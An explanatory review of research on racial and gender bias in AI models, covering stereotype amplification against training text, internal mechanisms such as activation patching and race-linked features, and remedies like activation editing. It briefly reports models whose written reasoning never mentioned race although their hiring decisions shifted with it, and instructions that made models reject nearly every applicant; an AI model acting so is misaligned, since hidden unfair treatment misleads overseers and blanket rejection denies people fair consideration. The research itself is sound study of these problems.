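| Simulated answers | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as real people | 52 and 48 | 20 | 1% |
| Wider gap | 60 and 40 | 20 | 20% |
| Same gap, less variety | 52 and 48 | 2 | 50% |
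| Narrower gap, even less variety | 51 and 49 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the gap is half its real size, yet group membership explains 50 times as much of the variation as it does in reality. Models could therefore make traits too predictive, as Chen and colleagues found, while also making the gaps between groups too small, as Wang and colleagues found. A high stereotyping index could mean that a model exaggerates the gap between Black and white people, or that it makes Black people's answers too similar to one another.

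There is good evidence that simulated people can be too similar to each other. When Chen and colleagues asked for one answer per person and repeated the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only 1.1% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 2.6%. Two real people with the same race, age, education and politics would disagree far more often. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested 22 questions on models before real people answered them, and its simulated respondents also agreed with each other too much. Training the models on an earlier round of the survey helped them identify the questions on which people disagreed most, but they still underestimated how much people disagreed.

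Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite. When they had models divide 1,000 imaginary people among the answers, the results were more varied than real ones. The format probably explains much of this, since a model dividing up a crowd will put some people in every category, while one answering for a single person tends to choose the most likely option. But the format can't explain everything, because when Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the median stereotyping index in the American survey fell for Llama 70B but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

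Collecting single answers from a model can distort even the gap between two racial groups. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a modest gap can become total, as in the earlier example with 60% and 40%, or disappear. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 58% for Black people and 54% for white people, every simulated person in both groups says yes.

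## Do models go beyond the associations in their training text?

A model that invents too many Black patients may only be copying an overrepresentation in its training text. Hansen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with RedPajama, a public dataset that stood in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. For every disease except hepatitis B, Black people made up a larger share of the racial mentions near the disease's name in RedPajama than of the people who actually have the disease. Their share was generally even higher among the patients GPT-4 invented, most clearly for high blood pressure, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis.

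This is a sign of amplification, but RedPajama isn't the text that GPT-4 learned from. A proper test needs a model whose training text is public, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Even then, whether a model appears to amplify an association can depend on which passages researchers compare with the prompt. Hansen and colleagues counted racial terms near any mention of a disease, including in research papers and on web forums, whereas GPT-4's task was to write a patient's case.

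### Captions that stated gender

The clearest demonstration comes from images and concerns gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written prompts and learned from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations with four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation:

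amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the amplification for engineers was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, and none of the prompts did. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender, but only 10% of those whose captions did not. The generated engineers were also 10% women, so the model did not amplify the imbalance found in captions that resembled its prompt.

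The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated gender for 68% of the female mechanics, compared with 30% of the male ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training images are women. About 6 women and 56 men would have captions that leave gender out, so women would be about 10% of that subset. A model that copied the subset would draw about 10% women when asked for "a mechanic", and would seem to have halved women's share.

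Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only those that don't state gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Those closest in wording to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Closest in wording and no stated gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
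| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| Only those that don't state gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer estimate of the amplification that remains when the wording is identical. Some of the 4.35 points also depended on a single phrase. Amplification was still 8.72 points with "A portrait photo of", compared with 1.11 with "A photo of the face of".

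Most of the measured excess came from a mismatch between how people write captions and how they write prompts. Developers might reduce that mismatch by rewriting the captions, but knowing the cause doesn't by itself help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men for every woman.

### The right passages for a prompt that states race

Seshadri and colleagues set aside captions that stated gender because their prompts did not. A prompt that includes "The patient is Black" does state race, so the rule has to run the other way, keeping the passages that state race in words and setting aside the rest. For a group A and some trait:

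text rate for A = passages that state A and attribute the trait / all passages that state A

Both counts should cover only text of the same kind as the prompt, such as case descriptions if the prompt is a case description. Subtracting the text rate for B gives the reference gap. The no-cue baseline needs its own reference, drawn from passages that don't state race.

The RedPajama percentages don't follow this rule, because they are based on counts of the racial terms that appear near each disease. To match a prompt that says a patient is Black, the count would have to include every passage about a Black patient, whatever the illness.

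Selective mention of race can make faithful copying look like exaggeration. In an invented collection of medical text, 10% of Black patients and 5% of white patients have a certain disease. Writers think race matters for this disease, so they state it for 60% of the Black patients who have it but only 20% of those who don't. They state it for 10% of white patients either way:

| Patients in the text | Have the disease, race stated | Don't have it, race stated | Disease rate where race is stated |
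|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Black patients | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 1,000 white patients | 5 | 95 | 5% |

The gap is 5 points among all the patients but 20 points in the passages that state race. A model that learned those passages perfectly would answer 25% and 5%. It would seem to amplify the gap by 15 points if a researcher compared its answers with all the patients, but not at all if the comparison was with the passages that state race.

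The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Writers mention race when it defies expectations, as in "the first Black chief executive", much as caption writers noted when a mechanic was female. Text that states race may then contain an unusually large share of Black executives, and a model that reproduced that share would seem to reverse the stereotype. Which habit dominates probably varies by topic. Hansen and colleagues counted how often race appears near a disease, but did not examine why writers mentioned it.

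A stricter matching rule leaves fewer passages, and few of the disease mentions in RedPajama had a racial term nearby in the first place. A model also learns about a group from passages that never name it, for example from people's names, so the matching passages don't fully predict its answers, though they are a fair standard for judging whether it exaggerates.

### Text comparisons for gender

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, avoided the problem of choosing passages by giving the model no prompt. They compared 250,000 texts generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 with its training text, counting how often short passages linked each of eight professions with words for one gender. The generated text was slightly less biased than the training text.

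Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode each word in its context, linked professions with gender more strongly than the training text did. They measured this by training a simple classifier to infer from the encoding of a word such as "nurse" which gender, if any, the passage associated with the nurse. Much of the excess did not appear in the text GPT-2 generated.

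Part of that excess may come from the change of method, since the classifier learned from human judgements and the figures for the training text came from a word count. When Bommasani and Liang applied both methods to Wikipedia, human judgements showed a much stronger association between nurses and women than the word count did (0.373 against 0.097, where 0 means an even split). The comparison of one text with another is more reliable because it used the same counting method for both.

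The later OLMo 7B, by contrast, was more gender-skewed than its training text before post-training. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted the gendered words in sentences about 220 occupations in Dolma, the model's published training text. They then prompted three versions of the model with text that left gender open, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter ...", and collected over 3 million responses. Their score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 to 85 to 15.

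| Text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Training text (Dolma) | 0.25 |
| Base model, before post-training | 0.35 |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.25 |

The base model's score was higher than Dolma's in 21 of 22 job sectors. The final model's score (last row) equals Dolma's (first row), but the final model did not return to the pattern in its training text. Dolma under-represented women, while the final model over-represented them in most occupations. The scores don't show this reversal because they measure only the size of an imbalance, not its direction. In healthcare support jobs, Dolma was almost evenly split (0.01) and the final model was far from even (0.37).

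The base model's excess is the best evidence here that a language model can exaggerate the associations in its training text, but the same objection applies to it as to the first result for images. Dolma contains sentences in which someone wrote "female mechanic" because it was unusual, and the prompts contained nothing similar. Thaler and colleagues also discarded responses with words for both genders, but they don't describe filtering the training text in the same way. Both differences could make Dolma look more balanced than the text that best matches the prompts.

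### Text comparisons for race

Soetan's audit of ClinicalBERT, the model trained on hospital notes, stated race in its prompts. It counts a difference as amplification when it runs in the opposite direction from the notes, which was true of 65.6% of the 32 significant differences and 80% of the 15 that concerned Black patients. Neither percentage measures how often the model exaggerated an association in the notes, because both count reversals and the audit never compared sizes. Even the differences that agreed with the notes in direction could be too large, too small or about right.

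The passages also differ from the prompts in how they indicate race. Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, whether or not the note mentioned it. The prompts stated race explicitly, as in "The black male patient requested not to unwrap", and Soetan acknowledges that such phrases may be rare in the notes. A model can learn little about the word "black" from a note that never mentions that the patient is Black. ClinicalBERT was also adapted from BERT, an earlier general-purpose model, so some of its associations may come from BERT's training text, which the audit didn't count.

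The audit's word counts look unreliable. In its main table of word rates, every figure for Black patients is a multiple of about 0.77 per 10,000 tokens, as would happen if the sample contained only about 13,000 tokens. In a sample of that size, "agreed" would have appeared seven times in notes on Black patients. One fewer appearance would move its rate from above the white rate to below it, and two of the reported contradictions would become agreements. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other higher for white patients. Its detailed tables list 17 significant results, not 32. The result for "refused", which is about twice as common in notes on Black patients, is more reliable. But the audit doesn't support its conclusion that the model itself created most of the bias.

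Another study used more suitable passages. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested pairs of sentences that name a group, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The pairs came from two standard collections, which contain 508 and 962 items on race along with others on gender, religion and more. For each pair, the researchers recorded which sentence the model found more probable. They then measured how strongly the training text linked the group with each adjective:

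PMI(group, word) = log₂ [P(group and word) / (P(group) × P(word))]

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is 0 if two words appear within 40 words of each other as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together twice as often as that. Subtracting the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy" shows which trait the text associates more strongly with Italy.

For OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two small models whose training text is public, the model's preference correlated with the way the text leaned. The correlation was absent before training and significant from the 2,000th training step onward. In OLMo 2 it remained after post-training, and it held within most of the bias types when each was considered separately.

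This count comes close to the matching rule for stated race because it covers passages that name the group. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the model's associations are stronger than the text's. Yahia and colleagues correlated ranks, so a model whose preferences were all half as strong as the text's associations would score the same as one whose preferences were all twice as strong. Measuring excess would require comparing sizes, for example by calculating how much naming the group shifts the model's odds of "lazy" against "diligent" and checking whether that shift is larger than the one in the text.

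The same study compared models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit posts moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two collections of sentences. So either the collections measure different things or the link between a particular source and racial bias is weak.

Work on race and disease has similar limits. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined disease associations in pretraining data. But Thaler and colleagues point out that it covered a limited corpus and, like other early work, dealt mainly with bias inside models rather than in their answers.

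### How a model could exceed its text

The simplest way is through decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words. Most systems have a setting called temperature, written τ, which adjusts the probability p of each option:

adjusted p(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / sum over all options j of p(j)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already likely. At 0.5 the formula squares each probability, so a split of 60/40 becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31. As the temperature approaches zero, the system always gives the likelier answer. Here are two models that have learned the rates in their text perfectly, one for a common trait and one for a rarer one:

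| Temperature | Common trait: group A, group B | Gap | Rarer trait: group A, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 20 points | 30%, 20% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 69%, 31% | 38 points | 16%, 6% | 10 points |
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 100 points | 0%, 0% | 0 points |

Lowering the temperature doesn't always widen a gap between groups. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between the two groups' rates of the rarer trait grows from 1.5 to 2.6, but at zero the trait disappears from both groups.

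Evidence on how much temperature matters in practice is mixed. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. By their estimates, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied the odds of a female character by about 2.5. This is the expected effect in occupations where the model already leaned toward women. Thaler and colleagues found that decoding settings and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. But most of that variation probably came from differences between occupations, so a setting could shift the share by several points and still explain little of the variation.

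Sparse data may also lead a model to go beyond the associations in its training text. In RedPajama, passages about tuberculosis mention Hispanic people less often than their share of real cases would suggest, yet GPT-4 over-represented Hispanic patients with the disease. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from very few passages, or form one indirectly. If some passages link a group with poverty and others link poverty with an illness, the model may connect the group with the illness even if no passage does. Counting how often the group and the illness appear together would miss this link. Sparse data could just as well shrink a gap between groups, because a model trained on few examples of a group with an illness may fall back on what it has learned about patients in general.

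Post-training can shift a model's associations beyond those in its training text, in either direction. Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 after each stage of post-training. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. If the base model made half of the characters in an occupation women, these odds would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women. The example answers don't explain the increase, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

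Training on preferences is one possible explanation for the later increases. It uses pairs of answers and pushes the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, so the model learns from the difference between them. In the pairs used for the earlier OLMo, both sets of answers mentioned men more than women, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model that keeps moving in that direction can end up favouring women even though neither set does. A similar process might explain why some models treat people with a stated minority race more favourably, though no one has traced it for race. Preference training doesn't explain the first and largest increase in OLMo 3, which happened before that training began.

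Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training left most stereotyped preferences in place. Both results can be true, because a model can start giving more of its characters women's names without changing which of two prewritten sentences it assigns a higher probability.

### What is known about current models

There is almost no direct evidence on this question for stated race in current models. ClinicalBERT dates from 2019 and fills in blanks instead of answering questions, the study of OLMo 2 and Pythia reports a correlation, and the comparison with GPT-4 relied on substitute text. Newer models have shown similar stereotypes to one another. All 23 models in *StereoTales* (2026) produced harmful associations in open-ended writing, and 12 of them linked Jewish people with finance. The study attributes the overlap to shared pretraining data and similar post-training. That would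 explain why the models share stereotypes, but not whether those stereotypes are weaker or stronger than the ones in their training text.

OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, because its training text and the model from each training stage are public. Researchers could collect case descriptions from that text that state a patient's race and count the diagnoses that follow. They could then give the opening lines of those descriptions to the model from each stage, sampling at a temperature of 1. If diagnoses differed more by race in the base model's output than in the original descriptions, pretraining would have amplified the difference. A change in a later model would point to post-training, and repeating the test at a lower temperature would show how much decoding adds to the difference.

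The prompts in such a test would have to state race, because results from prompts that don't specify a group may not apply to prompts that do. In the study of OLMo 3, post-training made stories about men more varied in content. Stories about women became significantly more varied after the later stages only when the model chose the person's gender, not when the prompt stated it.

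## What happens inside the model, and what reduces the effect?

Comparing a model's answers can show that a racial label changes a diagnosis, but not what the label does inside the model. In open models, researchers can read the internal values during a run and overwrite some of them. They can look for where a model encodes race and test whether changing the values there makes its answers fairer.

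A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer updates using the tokens that came before. The final layer's activations for the last token determine the probabilities for the next token.

### Copying a race from one prompt into another

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct, one of the early OLMo models, while it invented patients with a given disease. They began with gender:

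1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at one layer.
2. They asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis. At the same layer, they replaced the activations for the last piece of the disease's name with the saved ones.
3. They let the model continue and checked the patient's gender.

To find the right place, they patched one layer and one token at a time and calculated a score from the probability p that the model would write "Male":

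rewrite score = (p after patching − p before) / (1 − p before)

A patch that raises the probability from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it covers half of the gap between 20% and 100%. The highest scores came from layer 18. Without a patch, 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients were women. When the researchers patched layer 18 and at least doubled the copied values, every patient was a man, and the rest of the description barely changed.

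Race was harder to pin down. Before patching, 69% of the model's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients were Asian. Among real adult patients in the United States, the figures are about 37.6% and 21.1%. Patching an early layer (4) or the middle layers (18 to 20) changed the patients' race, but the best result depended on which race the researchers were trying to produce:

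| Disease | Race copied in | Highest share of patients of that race |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Black | 88% |
| Hepatitis B | White | 61% |
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 99% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 92% |
| Sarcoidosis | White | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 98% |

The results were also erratic. When the researchers copied "Hispanic" into layer 19 alone, 1% of the hepatitis B patients were Hispanic, but when they included the two neighbouring layers, 98% were. At layer 4, adding the neighbouring layers lowered the share from 98% to 20%. So where the model seems to store race depends partly on how researchers patch it.

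None of these patches corrects the model's exaggeration, because they mostly replaced one near-uniform group of patients with another instead of producing a realistic mixture. A model that makes 98% of sarcoidosis patients Hispanic is further from reality than one that makes 69% of them Black.

Ahsan and colleagues also used patching in place of a stated race. They gave OLMo 1,000 hospital notes on women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often with the activations for "Black" patched in than with those for "White". When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the gap was 4.3 points.

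The comparison is too rough to conclude that stating race hides about half of the bias. The 8.25 is an average over four wordings of the question, whose results varied widely (±5.8 points), while the 4.3 comes from a single wording. The researchers also doubled the patched values, which may have made the signal for "Black" stronger than any sentence in a medical note could.

### Neurons and features that respond to race

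Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for individual neurons associated with race in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a token's activations, and the text determines how strongly. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which racial group a text was about from the model's activations. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose patterns pointed in the same direction as the classifier's.

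Many of these neurons combined race with other concepts. One that matched Black people in Llama 3.1 8B favoured the words "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". Another, in Qwen2.5 7B, favoured "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". In all three models, some neurons that matched Native Americans favoured words about colonialism.

To test whether the neurons affected answers, Hu and colleagues had the models guess patients' race from sentences in hospital notes that gave only indirect clues, such as the patient's language. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Many white patients in these notes spoke Russian, which may explain the error. The researchers then reversed the effect of the neurons behind each model's main error and made it five times as strong. When they did this to the neurons tied to explicit racial words, the main error disappeared in all three models. Qwen got all of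 the targeted cases right, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. With a factor of 20 instead of five, Qwen answered "unknown" in 63% of cases.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with its "Asian" neurons suppressed will stop answering "Asian" whether or not the patient is Asian. A full test would also count the Asian patients it now gets wrong. Qwen and Mistral had made only 36 and 21 errors before the suppression. Guessing a patient's race is also not a medical decision, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment.

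Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested medical judgements and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American" and to some conditions more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

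The researchers then turned this feature up while the models read hospital notes. The share of patients that the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

This is good evidence that the models connect Black patients with violence, but the word "Black" in a note might have a far smaller effect than turning up the feature. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to turn it up partly by how many yes answers that produced. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so turning it up may make the model respond as if the note mentioned those too.

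### When "black" means a colour

A model can also fail to represent race when a reader might expect it to. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked the model explicitly how far it agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and tested it implicitly by having it pair such words itself.

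| Measure | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to explicit questions | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| "Black" paired with a negative word, guilt or a weapon | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated explicit bias but greatly increased implicit bias. To find out why, the researchers studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much more this raised the probability of "color" than that of "race". After post-training, the difference was 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt made clear that the words were colours (0.189). Before post-training, it was −0.022, so the model had no clear preference.

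Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model safeguards against racial bias but also makes it less likely to represent an ambiguous "black" as a race, so the safeguards don't take effect. If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. When they copied in activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased pairings in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" in a racial sense brought the figure down to 42.4%. The training result is weaker evidence than the result from copying activations, because the examples also described racial inequality and may have taught the model more than the meaning of the two words. Training all the layers also raised the share of responses that failed to give a proper answer from 0.7% to 16.8%.

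As in Bai and colleagues' word-list test, the 91.4% may reflect associations with the colours themselves rather than race. When Sun and colleagues used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, the biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. They count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging what users see, but it makes the result weak evidence of racial prejudice inside the model.

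The explanation also has little bearing on the statement "I am Black", because its meaning is clear. The explanation is more useful as a warning about remedies, since a model that no longer represents race can't detect when its answer is offensive.

### Why longer reasoning is only indirect evidence

Psychologists measure people's implicit associations by timing them as they sort words. Someone who takes longer to pair "Black" with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones presumably finds the first pairing harder. Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which work longer on pairings that go against stereotypes (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026).

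Models seem to reason at greater length when a task is harder. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared six models with people on dilemmas about which social media posts to moderate. When a model produced twice as many reasoning tokens for one pair of posts as for another, people also took longer on the first pair, by about 6% to 21% depending on the model.

But a model may reason longer about a pairing that defies a stereotype because the pairing is rarer in the training text, rather than because of prejudice. It might do the same with any unusual combination, including harmless ones. The extra reasoning may even help correct bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with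 the model and the kind of bias. If a model approves loans for a Black applicant and an otherwise identical white applicant but uses 300 tokens for the first and 200 for the second, the outcome is equal, though the difference in reasoning is still worth investigating.

Reasoning length also can't show amplification, because there is no real-world rate to compare it with. A hundred extra tokens don't correspond to any particular gap in approvals, so researchers still need to count the answers. Reasoning doesn't guarantee fair answers either. For example, the two reasoning models that invented patients made far too many of them Black.

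### What each remedy changes

Some remedies remove the cue effect entirely, while others can remove only the exaggeration. In the earlier invented example, 30% of group A and 20% of group B have a trait, but the model answers 60% for A and 10% for B, so its gap is 40 points too large. If a developer deletes the group label, the model answers 22% for everyone. This removes the cue effect and the exaggeration, but the model now understates the real difference by 10 points. If the developer instead supplies the true rates and the model uses them correctly, it answers 30% and 20%. This removes the exaggeration, and the remaining cue effects (+8 and −2 points from the 22% answer) match the real difference between the groups.

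Instructing a model to ignore race and editing race out of its activations are both meant to remove the effect of stated race on its answers. In hiring or lending, that is the right goal. Two applicants who differ only in race should get the same answer, so the correct gap is zero and any cue effect of race is excess.

| Remedy | Effect on the cue effect | Effect on the excess over a reference | Main weakness |
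|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the label | Eliminates it for stated race | Eliminates the part due to the label, but may leave a real difference understated | Other details still imply race |
| Telling the model to ignore race | Anything from eliminating it to making it worse | Reduces it only where the instruction works, and may overshoot | Depends on the model and the rest of the prompt |
| Supplying true rates | Should leave as much as the rates justify | Should eliminate it | Little evidence that models use the rates correctly |
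| Editing internal directions | Often reduces it | Reduces it where the correct gap is zero, but may erase real differences elsewhere | Requires access to the model's activations |

**Removing the label** is the only remedy here guaranteed to stop stated race from affecting the answer, because the prompt no longer contains it. In the mortgage study, this brought GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in interest rates close to that of real lenders. But models can often infer race from the rest of the prompt. Ahsan and colleagues point out that they can do this with medical notes even after every explicit mention of race is removed.

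Résumés have the same problem. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The universities may also differ in prestige, but a correction the researchers had derived from racial cues in other texts greatly reduced the gap, so race probably explained at least part of it.

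**Instructions** have worked least consistently. In the mortgage study, a one-sentence instruction against bias eliminated the approval gap. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions against bias on hiring decisions, signalling race mostly through names. The gaps were close to zero when the prompts were short and simple. They then added details a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, even though the instructions were still in the prompt.

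Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and required a yes-or-no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Wherever a racial gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description, which the researchers had suspected as the cause, made little difference. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

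Telling a small model not to discriminate can make its decisions more biased. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B decide on imaginary applicants for university places and jobs, using names to imply race. They scored how much decisions on otherwise identical applicants varied between four racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 50. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised the score from 13.5 to 19.6 for university places and from 8.6 to 20.3 for jobs. Some other instructions lowered it to zero by making the model reject everyone, so an audit needs to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

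Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or the white equivalent to medical cases and told the Gemma 2 models not to make assumptions based on race. This instruction significantly reduced the gap between answers for Black and white patients in four of five tasks. In the fifth, which asked about cocaine abuse, the models overcorrected and shifted toward answering yes for white patients.

**Supplying true rates** is the only one of the four remedies that aims to remove the excess and keep a justified difference. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for factual questions, having the model look up relevant documents before it answers, but they didn't test it. The rate also has to match the question. The Black share of sarcoidosis patients would help a model invent a realistic set of patients, but not diagnose a Black patient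 who has a cough.

**Editing internal directions** changes the activations instead of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts with Black cues and over texts with white cues. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model separates the groups. They then moved every token's activations, v, to the midpoint between the groups, b:

edited v = v − [(position of v along u) − b] × u

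If texts with Black cues average +3 along this direction and texts with white cues average −1, the edit moves every token to +1 and leaves its position in all other directions unchanged. The researchers made this edit at every layer for race and gender together. In four open models, the gaps in the realistic hiring prompts typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of closed models like GPT-4o don't have.

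Such edits may not carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Nguyen and Tan found a set of directions for race in Gemma 2B and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average over all races. This reduced the bias score by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring, but it worked badly when they presented the same information as a bulleted list.

When only names signaled race, Gemma admitted 62% of white and 50% of Black applicants, but when the prompt stated race, it admitted 19% of white and 57% of Black applicants. The edit derived from names lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8 when race was stated. But averaging all the activations at that layer, not just those for race, lowered it to 5.1, so the result doesn't show that the edit targeted race specifically. Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because they edited every layer and token of much larger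 models, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token.

Editing has also worked better on simple tasks than on realistic ones. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off their feature for Black patients, the Black share of invented patients with cocaine abuse fell from 88% to 46%, while an instruction lowered it only to 64%. The study treats a lower share as better, but without the real share for each condition, we can't tell whether a fall goes too far. When the models had to judge real hospital notes with a stated race, switching off seven to nine race-related features hardly changed the gap. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks race is spread more widely through the model and mixed up with medical concepts. If so, an edit strong enough to remove race might also remove useful medical information.

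### Should a model ignore race?

Three of these remedies are meant to make race irrelevant to the answer, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is not always fair. They found that a model could do well on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models by treating all groups alike. Those 32 tests do not require what they call difference awareness, the ability to recognise differences between groups when they matter. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates. Trying to be fair by ignoring such differences can also cause factual errors, as when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis.

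Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently. They calculated two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers that distinguish the groups / all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct answers that distinguish the groups / all answers that should count as distinctions made

The second measure's denominator is the number of correct distinctions plus the number of times the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't, it scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 on the first measure and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on the second.

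Ten models were tested in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, which had scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure. More capable models were better at telling when a distinction was appropriate, but no better at making the distinctions that the questions called for. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. With these instructions, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. A fairness instruction can therefore lead a model to answer wrongly even when it has the right fact, so supplying true rates may not be enough.

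Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the situation called for treating the groups differently and only then answer the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even though one of the other methods included example questions from the same test. A model could raise that score by treating groups differently in every situation, so it has to be read together with contextual awareness. Giving a model the correct answer to the first step also did not always improve its answer to the second.

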